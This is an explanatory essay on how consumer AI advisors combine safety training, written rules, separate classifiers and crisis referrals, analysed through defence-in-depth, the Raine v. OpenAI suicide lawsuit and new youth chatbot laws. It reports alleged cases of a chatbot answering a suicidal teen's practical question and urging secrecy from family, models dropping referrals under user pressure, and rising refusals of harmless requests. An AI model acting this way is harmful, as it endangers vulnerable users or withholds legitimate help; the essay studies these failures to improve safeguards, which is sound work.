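# Layered safeguards in consumer AI advisors: model training, written rules, separate classifiers and referral to outside help

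## What a consumer AI advisor is and what its four safeguards do

A consumer AI advisor is a chat product that gives advice directly to the public, without a professional checking the answer. People ask about test results, debts and disputes with landlords, and some are in distress when they write. A doctor who consults an AI system can discard a bad suggestion before the patient hears it. A consumer product has no such reviewer, so its maker has to build protection into the product itself.

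Makers usually combine four safeguards. They train the model to respond safely, write rules for it to follow, run separate programs called classifiers that look for signs of danger, and refer users to help outside the product, such as a crisis line. Engineers call this defence in depth. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996) describes it as overlapping provisions that make up for a failure before anyone comes to harm. AI companies have borrowed the term. Most of the published evidence on how their safeguards perform concerns suicide and self-harm.

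### Three products

More than 300 million people a week ask health questions of ChatGPT, OpenAI's general-purpose chatbot, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). Six months earlier the figure was 230 million, according to Fortune's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health in a push to become a hub* (2026). In July 2026 OpenAI began offering adults in the United States a feature called Health, which lets ChatGPT draw on their medical records and Apple Health data. OpenAI had first tested the feature with a limited group as a separate space inside the app, but over 70 per cent of that group's health conversations took place outside it, because health questions come up while people are planning meals or weekends. A maker therefore needs health safeguards throughout the product, not only in a health tab.

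Claude.ai is the consumer version of Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose model, and is open only to adults. Slingshot AI's July 2025 press release, *Slingshot Launches Ash, the First AI Designed for Therapy*, introduced Ash, a narrower product, as a free phone app for mental-health support.

All three companies say that their product does not replace professional care. Slingshot adds in its help text (the FDA, the US medical regulator, hosts a copy) that Ash "isn't built for crisis situations" and that users in an emergency should contact 988, the American suicide and crisis line. Some users bring up suicide or self-harm despite this disclaimer. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026), a study by Slingshot staff and university researchers, sampled 20,000 real Ash conversations, and an AI grader marked 800 of them as possibly involving suicidal thoughts or self-harm.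 Clinicians later cleared many of those they reviewed.

### The safeguards and their vocabulary

A language model produces text one piece at a time, based on its weights, the very large set of numbers that training adjusts. Safety training is the part of training that shapes how the model responds to risky requests and to people in distress. Anthropic describes using reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's appropriate answers so that similar ones become more likely. The rewards are based on feedback from people and on material that Anthropic wrote or generated to express the character it wants the model to have. Slingshot trained Ash's model on de-identified psychotherapy data and then on examples that experts had annotated. With GPT-5, OpenAI introduced safe completions, a method that trains the model to give a partial or high-level answer where full detail could be unsafe.

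Behavioural rules are written instructions on how the model should act. Some appear in published documents, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or the design principles Slingshot has set out for Ash. Others go into the system prompt, which is text that the application places before every conversation and that the user normally doesn't see. Anthropic publishes its own. *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), dated 9 November, covers much more than distress. On legal and financial questions, Claude should give users facts for their own decision rather than a confident recommendation. On over-the-counter medicine for a child, it should look up the product's official label, and if it can't find one, it should give no dose from memory.

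A classifier is a separate program, often a small AI model, that labels a message or conversation as risky or not. It typically produces a score, and the application acts when that score is above a set threshold. A miss (false negative) is a risky case that the classifier fails to catch, and a false alarm (false positive) is a harmless case that it labels as risky.

A classifier is usually measured by its sensitivity, specificity and precision. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 conversations are risky and the classifier flags 90 of them. Its sensitivity, the share of risky conversations it catches, is 90 per cent. If it also flags 198 of the 9,900 harmless conversations, its specificity, the share of harmless conversations it correctly leaves alone, is 98 per cent. Its precision, the share of flagged conversations that are risky, is only 31 per cent, because the false alarms outnumber the correct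 flags. Lowering the threshold would catch some of the ten missed conversations but also produce more false alarms.

Referral means pointing a user to help outside the product, such as a helpline, a doctor or a trusted friend. The model can do this in its answer, or the application can display a crisis banner, a notice with helpline details that the model does not write. OpenAI's August 2025 description of ChatGPT had the model supplying the helpline. Claude.ai and Ash show banners in addition to referrals in the model's answers.

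| Product | Safety training | Written rules | Separate classifier | Referral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Safe completions | Model Spec | Blocking classifiers | Helplines in the answer |
| Claude.ai | Reinforcement learning | System prompt | Suicide and self-harm classifier | ThroughLine banner |
| Ash | Psychology foundation model | Design principles | Two-stage risk classifier | Safety banner, 988 in the answer |

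### The path of one message

A user might write late one evening: "I lost my job in the spring and I'm tired of all of it. I don't see the point of carrying on. Please don't give me a helpline, I just want to talk." The process described next combines safeguards from different products. The check on the user's words and the banner come from Claude.ai and Ash, and the check on the finished answer comes from ChatGPT.

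The message goes first to the application code, the ordinary software around the model, which controls what to show, block or pass on. The code builds the model's input from the system prompt, the conversation so far and the new message, in that order. The model does not control these steps because it does not run until the code calls it.

A classifier also scores the message. If, for example, the score is 0.83 and the maker has set the threshold at 0.60, the code treats the conversation as one that may involve suicidal thoughts, and nothing the model writes can cancel that. Ash's classifier is strictly separate from the model, with no access to its internal state or answers. A positive result there also puts the conversation under closer monitoring for up to five turns. For some kinds of risk, Anthropic can also add a reminder to the text Claude reads when a classifier returns a positive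 result. This reminder only informs the model, which may give it too little weight.

The model then drafts an answer, and at this step the outcome does depend on the model. Under the November rules, Claude should put the user's wellbeing ahead of the task as asked, express concern directly, avoid running through safety-assessment questions, and offer resources. This user has asked not to be given a helpline. A well-trained model might acknowledge the request, keep talking, and still mention that a person is available tonight. It might also comply because its training has made it agreeable. No software forces the answer to match the system prompt, so any departure from the rules goes into the draft.

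A second classifier checks the draft before the user sees it. OpenAI writes in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that it automatically blocks ChatGPT responses that its classifiers identify as going against the model's safety training. The model cannot reverse a block, but the classifier can score a bad answer too low to block it. OpenAI acknowledged in the same post that some content had got through this way.

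Finally, the code displays the banner because the first score passed the threshold, regardless of what the model wrote or what the user asked for. The user can ignore the banner. On Claude.ai, its helpline details come from ThroughLine, a company that maintains a directory of helplines in more than 170 countries.

If the first classifier had returned 0.50, no banner would have appeared, and the user would have depended on the model to bring up outside help. This is always the case in products where only the model makes referrals.

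### Weights, text and code

The four safeguards are implemented in three ways. Safety training changes the model's weights, behavioural rules are written as text, and code acts on a classifier's score or displays a banner. Referral to outside help can be implemented in any of these ways. The method determines who can change a safeguard, how quickly they can change it, and how firmly it constrains the advisor.

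Only the developer of these products has the model weights needed for retraining, and the public usually gets the result as a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published that June, reports that testers found the new model handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than its predecessors. Instead of waiting for a new model, Anthropic updated the system prompt on Claude.ai, which it says largely dealt with the problem, and left the fix in training to future releases.

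Training makes a model much more likely to behave safely but does not guarantee it. Anthropic tested Fable 5 with single harmful requests in seven languages and sixteen policy areas. The model avoided helping with the harm 96.94 per cent of the time without a system prompt and 98.51 per cent of the time with the Claude.ai prompt, so the prompt cut failures by about half. Refusals of harmless requests rose about fiftyfold, though only from 0.01 to 0.49 per cent.

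A system prompt is much quicker to change than a model's training. Willison (2026), a software developer who follows these prompts, notes that Anthropic gave Claude Haiku 4.5 a new one in January 2026, three months after the original, when the model was already on the market. Breunig (2026), in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, compares successive versions and calls some of the additions hot fixes, meaning urgent repairs to a running product. One addition bars Claude from telling people that self-harm works or helps, even when they say so themselves. Breunig assumes that Anthropic also trains for this, and reads the new line as an extra nudge against the model's habit of affirming the user.

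Deleting a rule is just as quick. The same revision removed a passage telling Claude not to foster over-reliance on itself or encourage people to keep talking to it. Breunig doesn't know why, but suggests the rule may have made conversations end too abruptly or reduced use. The rules also differ between models. The line about self-harm appears in Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), dated 1 September, but not in the wellbeing rules in the November prompt for Opus 5. Users can switch models partway through a conversation, so the written rules can change during it.

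The model receives its written rules and the user's words as one run of text, and only training inclines it to give the rules priority. How closely it follows them therefore depends on that training. In long test conversations about child safety, the Claude.ai version of Fable 5 behaved appropriately in 96 per cent of cases, against 88 per cent for the bare model. The Claude.ai version of the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 did worse than the bare model, at 85 per cent against 92. The margins of error for Sonnet's two scores just touch, so the drop may be partly noise, but it is a good reason to retest a prompt with each model that will use it.

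Rules written in code, by contrast, apply the same way every time. If an engineer sets the banner to appear when a score exceeds 0.60, it will appear at 0.61 however long the conversation and however persuasive the user. A company can change the rule or its threshold without changing the model. But the code fixes only what happens after a message is scored. The classifier that produces the score has its own weights and can misjudge a message just as the main model can. OpenAI traced its failures to block content to classifiers that underestimated the content's severity, and said it was tuning the thresholds.

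Because of this distinction, two advisors built on the same model can protect their users very differently. Outside developers who use Claude through an API, a connection that lets their software call the model directly, get its safety training but not the Claude.ai system prompt. The crisis banner in Anthropic's suicide and self-harm protocol is a feature of the company's own consumer app. In its discussion of child safety, Anthropic encourages outside developers to add comparable system-prompt safeguards.

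The phrase "defence in depth" comes from the trench systems of the First World War. *Defense in Depth*, a short history from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), traces the idea's nuclear use to the Second World War plutonium reactors at Hanford, Washington, which had multiple "lines of defense". It dates the phrase itself to 1958 for Hanford's plutonium extraction processes and to 1965 for civilian reactors. Drouin (2016), in *How the NRC Uses a Defense-in-Depth Approach Today to Protect the Public*, quotes the US Atomic Energy Commission's 1957 statement of the principle, which says that even if an accident destroyed the reactor core, the public would be in danger only if two more lines of defence also failed.

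## Deciding whether one safeguard is enough

Every safeguard beyond a well-trained model costs money, can slow the product down and brings its own false alarms, so a maker needs a reason to add one. There are five common reasons, some stronger than others.

### Reasons for a second safeguard

No known safeguard is reliable enough by itself. Even with its system prompt, Anthropic's Fable 5 failed a small share of single-request tests, and with a large user base, even a small failure rate means many failures. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, estimated in September 2025 that about 1,500 people a week die by suicide after probably having talked about it with ChatGPT. The *First Amended Complaint* (2025) in Raine v. OpenAI, a lawsuit over one such death, quotes this estimate, which is rough and does not show whether the chatbot contributed to the deaths. If a million people a week described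 a serious risk and the model answered 99 per cent of them well, 10,000 would still get a bad answer. A second safeguard that caught half of those failures would prevent 5,000 bad answers a week.

This argument is incomplete. A failure rate shows that a model is imperfect, but judging whether it is good enough also requires a target. Chemical engineers first decide how often they could tolerate an accident, then add protection until the estimated accident rate falls below that figure. An AI company that has never written down how many bad answers it would accept can't tell whether one safeguard, or even four, would be enough.

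Safeguards also fail in different ways. An agreeable model may stop mentioning a helpline if a user keeps asking it to. A classifier doesn't converse with the user, so this pressure doesn't affect it, but it may misread slang or a joke. A banner can fail because of a software bug that has no effect on the model. These differences help only if the safeguards miss different cases in practice, and sometimes they miss the same ones. If a man describes a heart attack as heartburn, the model and the classifier receive the same misleading words, and both may miss the emergency.

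The safeguards can also work from different information. "I've decided. Thanks for everything" is harmless in a conversation about a job offer but alarming after an hour of talk about hopelessness. A classifier that scores single messages can't distinguish these cases, but the model receives the whole conversation. The application can have information that the model lacks, such as the age on the account or how many earlier conversations a classifier has flagged. This is probably the most dependable of the five reasons, because the maker decides what information each safeguard receives and doesn't have to rely on two models happening to make different mistakes.

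Speed of repair is another reason to have some protection outside the model's weights. An engineer can change a threshold or a system prompt within hours, as with Anthropic's prompt fix for Fable 5, while retraining takes weeks. But a fix made that quickly has had little testing, so quick repair is a poor reason to leave the weights as they are.

Finally, a separate check leaves a record. If the application stores each score with the time and the action it took, an auditor can count how many messages scored above 0.60 last month and how many of those users got a banner. If the model alone misjudges a message, the only record is the conversation, which somebody has to find and read. The stored scores are a privacy risk, since they amount to a list of people in distress. They also do little for the person who wrote the message unless somebody, or some code, acts on them.

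### The Swiss cheese model and independent layers

The best-known picture of defence in depth comes from James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester. In *Human error* (2000), an article in the British Medical Journal, he compared an organisation's defences to slices of Swiss cheese standing one behind another. Each slice has holes that open, close and move, and harm gets through when holes in all the slices briefly line up.

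Reason traced the holes to two causes. Active failures are slips and violations by people in direct contact with the patient or the machine. Latent conditions are weaknesses that designers and managers build in, often long before anything goes wrong. In a consumer advisor, a bad answer corresponds to an active failure, while a threshold set too high or a badly judged rule about suicide is a latent condition. Latent conditions deserve more of a maker's attention because a single one can open holes in several slices.

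The picture gives no way to tell whether two slices are really separate. Industrial safety has a stricter method for that, called layer of protection analysis. The Center for Chemical Process Safety, an American industry body, set it out in *Layer of Protection Analysis* (2001). An engineer takes one accident scenario, estimates how often it would begin, and then gives credit for each layer that could stop it. To earn credit, a layer has to meet three conditions:

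- It must be effective, which means that it detects the problem, decides what to do and acts in time to prevent the harm.
- It must be independent of whatever started the accident and of every other layer that gets credit.
- It must be auditable, so that somebody can test it and show that it works.

Suppose a fuel tank's level controller fails once in ten years and lets the tank overfill. An alarm that relies on an operator to respond fails one time in ten, and an automatic shut-off fails one time in a hundred, so the estimate is one overflow in 10,000 years. If the alarm reads the same sensor as the controller, it is left out of the calculation, because the fault that overfills the tank also silences the alarm. The estimate then becomes one overflow in 1,000 years.

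In December 2005, two safeguards failed at Buncefield, a fuel depot north of London. A tank gauge stuck, so the control-room alarms that depended on it did not sound while petrol kept flowing in. The depot also had a separate high-level switch, but it was inoperable because staff had not fitted the padlock that held its test lever in the working position. The tank overflowed and the vapour exploded. British regulators reported in *Buncefield: Why did it happen?* (2011) that the people who installed and ran the switch did not fully understand how it worked.

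A consumer advisor does not come out of this test with four layers. The table shows what each safeguard depends on.

| Safeguard | What it depends on | Independent of the trained model? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety training | The model's weights | No, it is the model |
| Written rules | The same model following them | No |
| Referral in the answer | The same model bringing it up | No |
| Classifier on the user's message, with a banner | Its own weights, ordinary code | Largely |
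| Classifier on the draft answer | Its own weights, the maker's definition of a bad answer | Partly |

On a strict count, a product with all four safeguards has about two layers, one in the model and one in the code. The product has only one layer if the model alone makes referrals and no code acts on a classifier's score. Adding rules to the system prompt can improve the model layer, as it did for Fable 5, but does not create another layer.

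A separate classifier is less independent of the model than it looks, because one company usually writes the policy that shapes the model's training, the system prompt and the instructions for the people who label the classifier's examples. If that policy wrongly permits an answer, the model will tend to give it and the classifier will tend to let it through. Adding a second classifier won't help much with this kind of error, but having a clinician from outside the company review the policy might.

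### Objections to adding safeguards

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that safety devices can themselves cause accidents. He was writing about systems whose parts interact in ways nobody foresaw and are tightly coupled, meaning that one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in. Adding devices creates more possible interactions. In 1966 the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit partially melted down after a piece of zirconium that the builders had added as an extra safety measure came loose and blocked the coolant.

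Equivalents are easy to imagine in a chat product, even when each part works as designed. A person discloses a suicidal thought for the first time, a classifier blocks the model's draft because it discusses suicide, and the person gets an error message. Or the model generates a promise that the conversation is just between the two of them, and a crisis banner appears underneath.

Perrow's argument applies less here than to a reactor, because the maker can keep the parts simple and the connections few. A banner that appears beside the answer without changing it can interfere with very little. When a classifier blocks a draft, the code can show a short, caring message that a clinician wrote in advance. The argument applies most to safeguards that affect one another, such as reminders inserted into the model's text, and a maker should want better evidence before adding those.

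People may also take less care when they expect another layer to catch their mistakes. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan applied this idea to the guarding of nuclear sites after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when many experts wanted more guards. He warned that extra guards could make a site less secure in three ways. In a common-mode error, one fault defeats the whole system, as when an added guard is working for the thieves. In social shirking, each guard does less because the others are there. In overcompensation, the organisation feels safer and takes more risks.

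In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan added guards to a computer simulation of a generic security system. The results supported two of Sagan's three mechanisms, including common-mode error. Because the simulation starts from Sagan's hypotheses, it can show that they are consistent with each other, but not how often the mechanisms affect real organisations.

A classifier performs the same whether or not there is a good model behind it, but the people who build each safeguard may put in less effort when they know the other exists. A training team can leave the awkward cases to the classifier, while the classifier team raises its threshold to cut false alarms because the model usually responds safely. The remedy is to give each safeguard its own owner and target, and to test it with the others switched off.

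Overcompensation is harder to prevent because it can look like a reasonable decision. In October 2025 Altman wrote that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of concern for mental health, but could now safely relax the restrictions in most cases because it had mitigated the serious problems and had new tools. That may have been right, since needless restrictions harm users. But the reasoning is sound only if the new tools protect people at least as well as the old restrictions did, and somebody has to measure that before the change.

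A related worry is that a company that can point to a classifier, a banner and a page of rules, even weak ones, will find it easier to release a model that handles distress badly. Stanford's summary of Sagan's article describes a similar temptation after a disaster, when leaders need to show that they are doing something and adding guards is the simplest way. Critics already make this charge against AI companies. Eight American states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, and according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), they accuse the company of putting up a façade of safety and say that some of its guardrails are easy to get around. The allegations go well beyond mental health. A maker can answer the worry by testing the bare model and publishing the result next to the full product's, as Anthropic did for Fable 5. Outside developers get only the bare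 model, so they depend on its result.

The most serious objection to layering is that one very good model might work better than several poor safeguards. A strong model can tell a novelist's question from a suicidal person's, which a small classifier often can't do. The classifier's false alarms put helpline banners in front of people who are grieving or doing homework, and users who keep seeing banners they don't need may stop reading them. On this view, the maker should spend its money on the model.

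This is probably right as advice on what to spend money on first, but a maker who already has the very good model is choosing between that model alone and that model with a check behind it. The check is worth having if the harm it prevents, in cases the model gets wrong, outweighs the harm from its false alarms. Even a poor classifier can be worth having if the action it triggers is mild, like showing a banner, but it may not be if the action is severe, like ending the conversation. The calculation also changes as models improve, because the few cases that a better model still gets wrong will tend to be hard ones, which a weak classifier is likely to miss as well.

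One safeguard can be enough where a mistake does little harm and the user can notice and correct it. For advice on wording a complaint to a landlord, for example, a trained model with sensible rules will do. A second layer makes sense where the harm is serious or irreversible and the user is in no condition to catch the error, as with suicide, overdoses and many medical emergencies. In those cases, at least one layer should be separate from the model and able to act when it detects danger.

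### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old student in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. He had used ChatGPT with the GPT-4o model regularly since September 2024, at first for schoolwork. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and Altman in August 2025. According to both the parents and OpenAI, ChatGPT had some form of all four safeguards: a model with safety training, written rules, a classifier that scored messages for self-harm, and answers that referred users to help. No court has yet established which of the following allegations are true.

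The parents allege that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of their son's messages for self-harm. It scored 181 of them above 50 per cent confidence and 23 above 90 per cent. The flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. According to the complaint, OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation.

If those figures are right, the main problem was that the alleged system did not act on the danger it detected, rather than that someone chose the wrong threshold. Messages would have crossed a threshold of 0.50 181 times and a threshold of 0.90 23 times. An engineer doing a layer of protection analysis would therefore give the system no credit. It is still unclear which scores existed at the time. The complaint describes them as real-time records, but it also cites OpenAI's Moderation API, which outsiders can run on old messages.

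The classifier allegedly missed the most important item, the last photograph that Raine uploaded, hours before he died, which it scored at 0 per cent for self-harm risk. In the reply quoted in the complaint, ChatGPT acknowledged what the photograph meant but answered his practical question anyway. The two safeguards failed in different ways, as the argument for redundancy predicts, but this did not protect Raine because nothing in the product connected the model's recognition, or the months of earlier flags, to any action.

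The parents argue that OpenAI could have intervened, because ChatGPT already refused requests for copyrighted books and blocked some images. But the book refusal they quote reads like an ordinary answer from a trained model, not like code cutting off a conversation, so it is poor evidence that OpenAI had a working mechanism for ending dangerous chats. It does suggest that the company could train a model to refuse consistently when it chose to.

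The parents put most weight on changes to the written rules. They describe three versions:

- Guidelines dated July 2022 told ChatGPT to refuse requests for several kinds of content, including content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts acts of self-harm".
- The first Model Spec, published on 8 May 2024, five days before the launch of GPT-4o, told ChatGPT to let users feel heard, encourage them to seek support and give crisis resources where applicable. It also said that the assistant "should not change or quit the conversation".
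- The revision of 12 February 2025 left suicide and self-harm off the list of disallowed content. It dealt with them in a section on taking extra care in risky situations, which asked the assistant to try to prevent imminent harm.

The parents say OpenAI replaced a flat refusal with an instruction to keep people talking, and did so to increase engagement. The documents they quote support part of this, since they include an instruction to stay in the conversation, which is plainly a different approach from "I can't answer that". But the 2022 text covers requests for content that promotes or depicts self-harm. It does not obviously cover a teenager who writes that life feels meaningless, although the parents read it in their complaint as banning any discussion of suicide. The later rules also kept a ban on encouraging or enabling self-harm, and the parents themselves say at one point in the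 complaint that the Model Spec still required ChatGPT to refuse self-harm requests. The quoted texts can't establish the motive. A company might tell its model to stay because a refusal may make a person in crisis feel rejected.

The parents argue that all the later safety measures lie "downstream" of the decision to drop the refusal rule, which is a version of the case for one strong safeguard over several weak ones. Their own evidence counts against this argument, because they cite OpenAI's admission that safety training can weaken over long exchanges, and a refusal rule works only as well as the model's training to follow it. A rule enforced in code would not have weakened in that way. It also would not have forced a choice between refusing and listening, because an application can display a helpline or pass a conversation to a human reviewer while the model continues to respond.

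OpenAI answered the lawsuit in November 2025. The company said ChatGPT had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI called the death a tragedy and said a full reading of the chat history showed it "was not caused by ChatGPT". It also said Raine had told the chatbot about significant risk factors, including recurring suicidal thoughts, that began several years before he first used it.

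The counts of 377 flags and 100 referrals can both be accurate. A referral that a user has ignored dozens of times is unlikely to work on the next attempt, and an application that counted its referrals could have tried something else. These referrals also came from the same model that, according to the parents, urged their son to keep his suicidal thoughts from his family. When one model both makes the referral and undermines it, the product has no second layer at that point. The earlier risk factors may matter a good deal to a court deciding what caused the death, but they matter less to a designer, because the safeguards exist for people with a history of suicidal thoughts.

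The case has not reached a verdict. At the end of January 2026, Judge Stephen M. Murphy of the San Francisco Superior Court ordered that it proceed together with similar lawsuits against OpenAI. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) put the number at 13, and MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) put it at 12. All of them were on hold until a trial judge took over. That judge, Ethan Schulman, approved a team of lawyers in August to lead for the plaintiffs, as MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports. The group had grown to 33 lawsuits by 1 December 2026, according to *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) in The San Francisco Focal, a small local outlet. KQED's *Families Suing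 OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*, published the same day, describes the families' fight as continuing.

Much now depends on whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI says it is a service, which would take it outside the stricter standards of product liability law. If the court treats it as a product, the families can argue that its design was defective. Under one California test they cite, a design is defective if its dangers outweigh its benefits. They would then argue that OpenAI could have used a safer design, in which the system that flagged their children's messages could also have stopped the conversation.

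## Listing the situations the advisor must handle

The maker of an AI advisor needs a list of the situations that can end in harm, with a description of a good and a bad response to each. An instruction to "be safe" is too vague, because the people who train the model and the people who build the classifier will interpret it differently, and nobody can check whether the product met it.

### OpenAI's taxonomies

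OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) sets out a process with five steps:

1. Define the problem by mapping the different kinds of harm.
2. Start measuring it, using tests, real conversations and user research.
3. Ask outside experts in mental health and safety to review the definitions and policies.
4. Reduce the risk through further training and changes to the product.
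5. Measure again, and repeat the work where necessary.

OpenAI puts the definitions into detailed guides it calls taxonomies. Each one describes the features of one kind of sensitive conversation and how OpenAI does and doesn't want the model to behave in it. OpenAI uses these guides to teach the model and to track its performance. Using the same definitions for both keeps training and testing consistent, but it also hides omissions. If the guide to conversations about suicide leaves out people who write about being a burden, neither the training nor the test covers them, so the score stays high. Outside experts may spot the gap, as may staff who read real conversations that fit no entry.

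OpenAI began with psychosis and mania because they are relatively common emergencies with intense symptoms. It did not start with depression because its work on suicide already dealt with the most acute form. The company warns that its taxonomies and methods keep changing, so later measurements may not be comparable with earlier ones. If a team numbers the versions of its list and reruns old tests after each revision, it can tell an improvement in the model from a change in the definition.

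### Seven classes of situation

| Class | Wanted response | Response to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | Show concern, keep listening, point to a helpline, a professional or a trusted person | Information on methods, or a bare refusal |
| Psychosis and mania | Take the fear seriously without confirming the belief, and suggest medical help | Agreement with a delusion, or ridicule |
| Emotional reliance | Stay friendly and encourage contact with other people | Any suggestion that the chatbot can replace them |
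| Medical emergency | Tell the user to call emergency services before anything else | A long list of possible causes |
| Eating disorder | Express concern and suggest a doctor or specialist service | Calorie targets or weight-loss tips |
| Threat to others | Calm the user, refuse to help with the threat, urge distance and outside help | Taking the user's side against the person named |
| Serious money or legal decision | Explain the facts, risks and deadlines, and suggest an adviser before any irreversible step | A confident recommendation based on half the facts |

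The responses for psychosis, mania and emotional reliance follow OpenAI's published aims, and the one for suicide and self-harm also draws on Anthropic's. The other four are reasonable starting points that doctors and lawyers would need to check.

OpenAI gives sample replies for two of the classes. In one, a user believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The reply acknowledges the fear, states plainly that no outside force can do this, offers calming exercises, and suggests contacting a professional, a friend or a doctor. In the other, a user prefers talking to AI over talking to people, and the reply is warm but presents the chatbot as an addition to human company. OpenAI's taxonomy covers exclusive attachment that comes at the expense of the user's relationships, wellbeing or obligations, but not ordinary enjoyment.

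Some dangerous requests look routine. A request for a low-calorie meal plan is ordinary unless the user said ten messages earlier that they are underweight and keep fainting, so the entry for eating disorders has to describe whole conversations as well as single messages. For money and law, it is hard to decide what counts as serious. One workable test is whether the decision is difficult to reverse or large compared with what the user owns, which would cover signing over a house or ignoring a court summons. Without such a limit, the advisor would tell users to see a lawyer even for a question about a phone contract.

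Each class also needs harmless and ambiguous examples. If a list contained only dangerous cases, an advisor that treated every mention of suicide as an emergency would pass every test. Anthropic groups its single-message tests on suicide and self-harm into clear risk (such as a person in crisis asking for methods), benign requests (such as questions about prevention research), and ambiguous cases (such as fiction or indirect hints of distress).

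### One entry in four forms

The user who wrote "I don't see the point of carrying on" belongs under an entry for indirect signs of suicidal thoughts. The entry might cover people who say that life isn't worth living, or that others would be better off without them, but don't mention a plan. The advisor should express concern, keep listening and mention that a person is available now. Each safeguard needs the entry in a different form.

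| Safeguard | What the entry becomes |
|---|---|
| Safety training | Varied example messages with answers that clinicians have written or rated; training rewards answers that show concern and mention human help |
| Written rule | "If someone hints at not wanting to live, say that you are concerned and mention that they can talk to a person now." |
| Classifier label | "Possible suicidal thoughts, indirect": yes for "I don't see the point of carrying on", no for "I don't see the point of carrying on with this spreadsheet" |
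| Referral | When the score passes the threshold, the code displays a banner with a helpline for the user's country |

Drafting the entry brings up questions that teams would otherwise answer differently. For example, this user also asked not to be given a helpline. The training team might reward an answer that respects the request, while the author of the rule might insist on a referral. To settle this, the entry could require the model to mention human help once, briefly, and not to press it.

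The safeguards don't all need to cover the same situations. Anthropic designed its detection system to also respond when a user wants to help someone else in distress or is working with fiction that centres on suicide. A banner does little harm to a novelist, but an answer that treats the novelist as suicidal would be wrong. The classifier's label can therefore cover more situations than the training target, as long as the list records both boundaries. Testers can then hold back some of the example messages from training and use them to test each safeguard separately.

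### How often clinicians agree

Someone must decide whether the advisor's response to each listed situation is good, and experts often disagree. For OpenAI, psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 ChatGPT responses involving mental health, suicide and emotional reliance. When they rated the same response as desirable or undesirable, they agreed 71 to 77 per cent of the time.

Agreement of 71 to 77 per cent is lower than it sounds, because people guessing at random between two equally likely labels would agree half the time. It also limits what an accuracy figure can mean. If every response has a correct rating, and each clinician independently gets it wrong equally often in both directions, this level of agreement implies that each clinician is right about 82 to 87 per cent of the time. A flawless model graded by one such clinician would therefore score only 82 to 87 per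 cent.

A model can still score higher with an automated grader, which applies one standard consistently. OpenAI's grader found the new GPT-5 compliant in 91 per cent of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm. This figure measures how well the answers match OpenAI's taxonomy, not how many would satisfy a particular psychiatrist.

Disagreement among raters can also make a real improvement look smaller. If a new model cuts its bad answers from 40 per cent to 10, a fall of three quarters, but clinicians misjudge 15 per cent of both good and bad answers, they will mark 43 per cent of the old model's answers as bad and 22 per cent of the new one's, a fall of only about half. This may partly explain why OpenAI's clinicians saw smaller gains than its automated tests did. On psychosis, mania and similar emergencies, the clinicians found 39 per cent fewer undesired responses, while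 the failure rate measured by the automated grader fell from 73 per cent to 8. The gap could also arise because the clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o while the grader compared it with an earlier GPT-5, or because OpenAI had trained the new model towards the same taxonomy that the grader applied.

A maker can reduce the noise by having three or five clinicians rate each response and publishing their agreement rate beside the model's score. Responses they disagree on should have their own category. Sometimes both answers are acceptable, and the entry should permit both. In other cases the clinicians have read an ambiguous entry differently, and rewriting it will help more than retraining the model. A difference of two or three points between models means little until the maker has done this.

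### Users under 18

The list for a child is longer and stricter than the list for an adult. California's SB 1119, whose text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires makers to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from doing certain things with a child, including encouraging disordered eating or harm to others, simulating romantic interest, and attempting to diagnose or treat the child unless the product is a regulated medical device. The chatbot may not claim to be capable of emotion or encourage the child to rely on it for emotional support.

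Those limits would change OpenAI's sample reply on emotional reliance. In it, the chatbot says it is "really glad" the user enjoys talking with it and can be there at any time. Many clinicians might accept that reply for an adult. For a 15-year-old in California, the first part comes close to claiming emotion and the second to inviting the user to rely on the chatbot.

New York goes further with New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October. It bans a dozen "unsafe" features for minors, including flattery, personal opinions and unprompted questions about feelings that go beyond a direct response. In ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026), Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit, points out that several categories are broad or undefined, and asks "where ordinary conversational responsiveness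 ends and prohibited behavior begins". This matters in a crisis, when a teenager's vague message may call for a direct question about how they are.

Another New York provision could weaken a safeguard by barring a chatbot from using what a minor said about their health more than twelve hours earlier or in any previous session. Read literally, this would stop the chatbot from considering on Wednesday that a minor had disclosed suicidal thoughts on Monday. The system in the Raine case allegedly lacked this kind of memory. California also turns off long-term memory for children by default, but exempts information needed for the child's safety. New York's attorney general can write detailed rules and could clarify the point.

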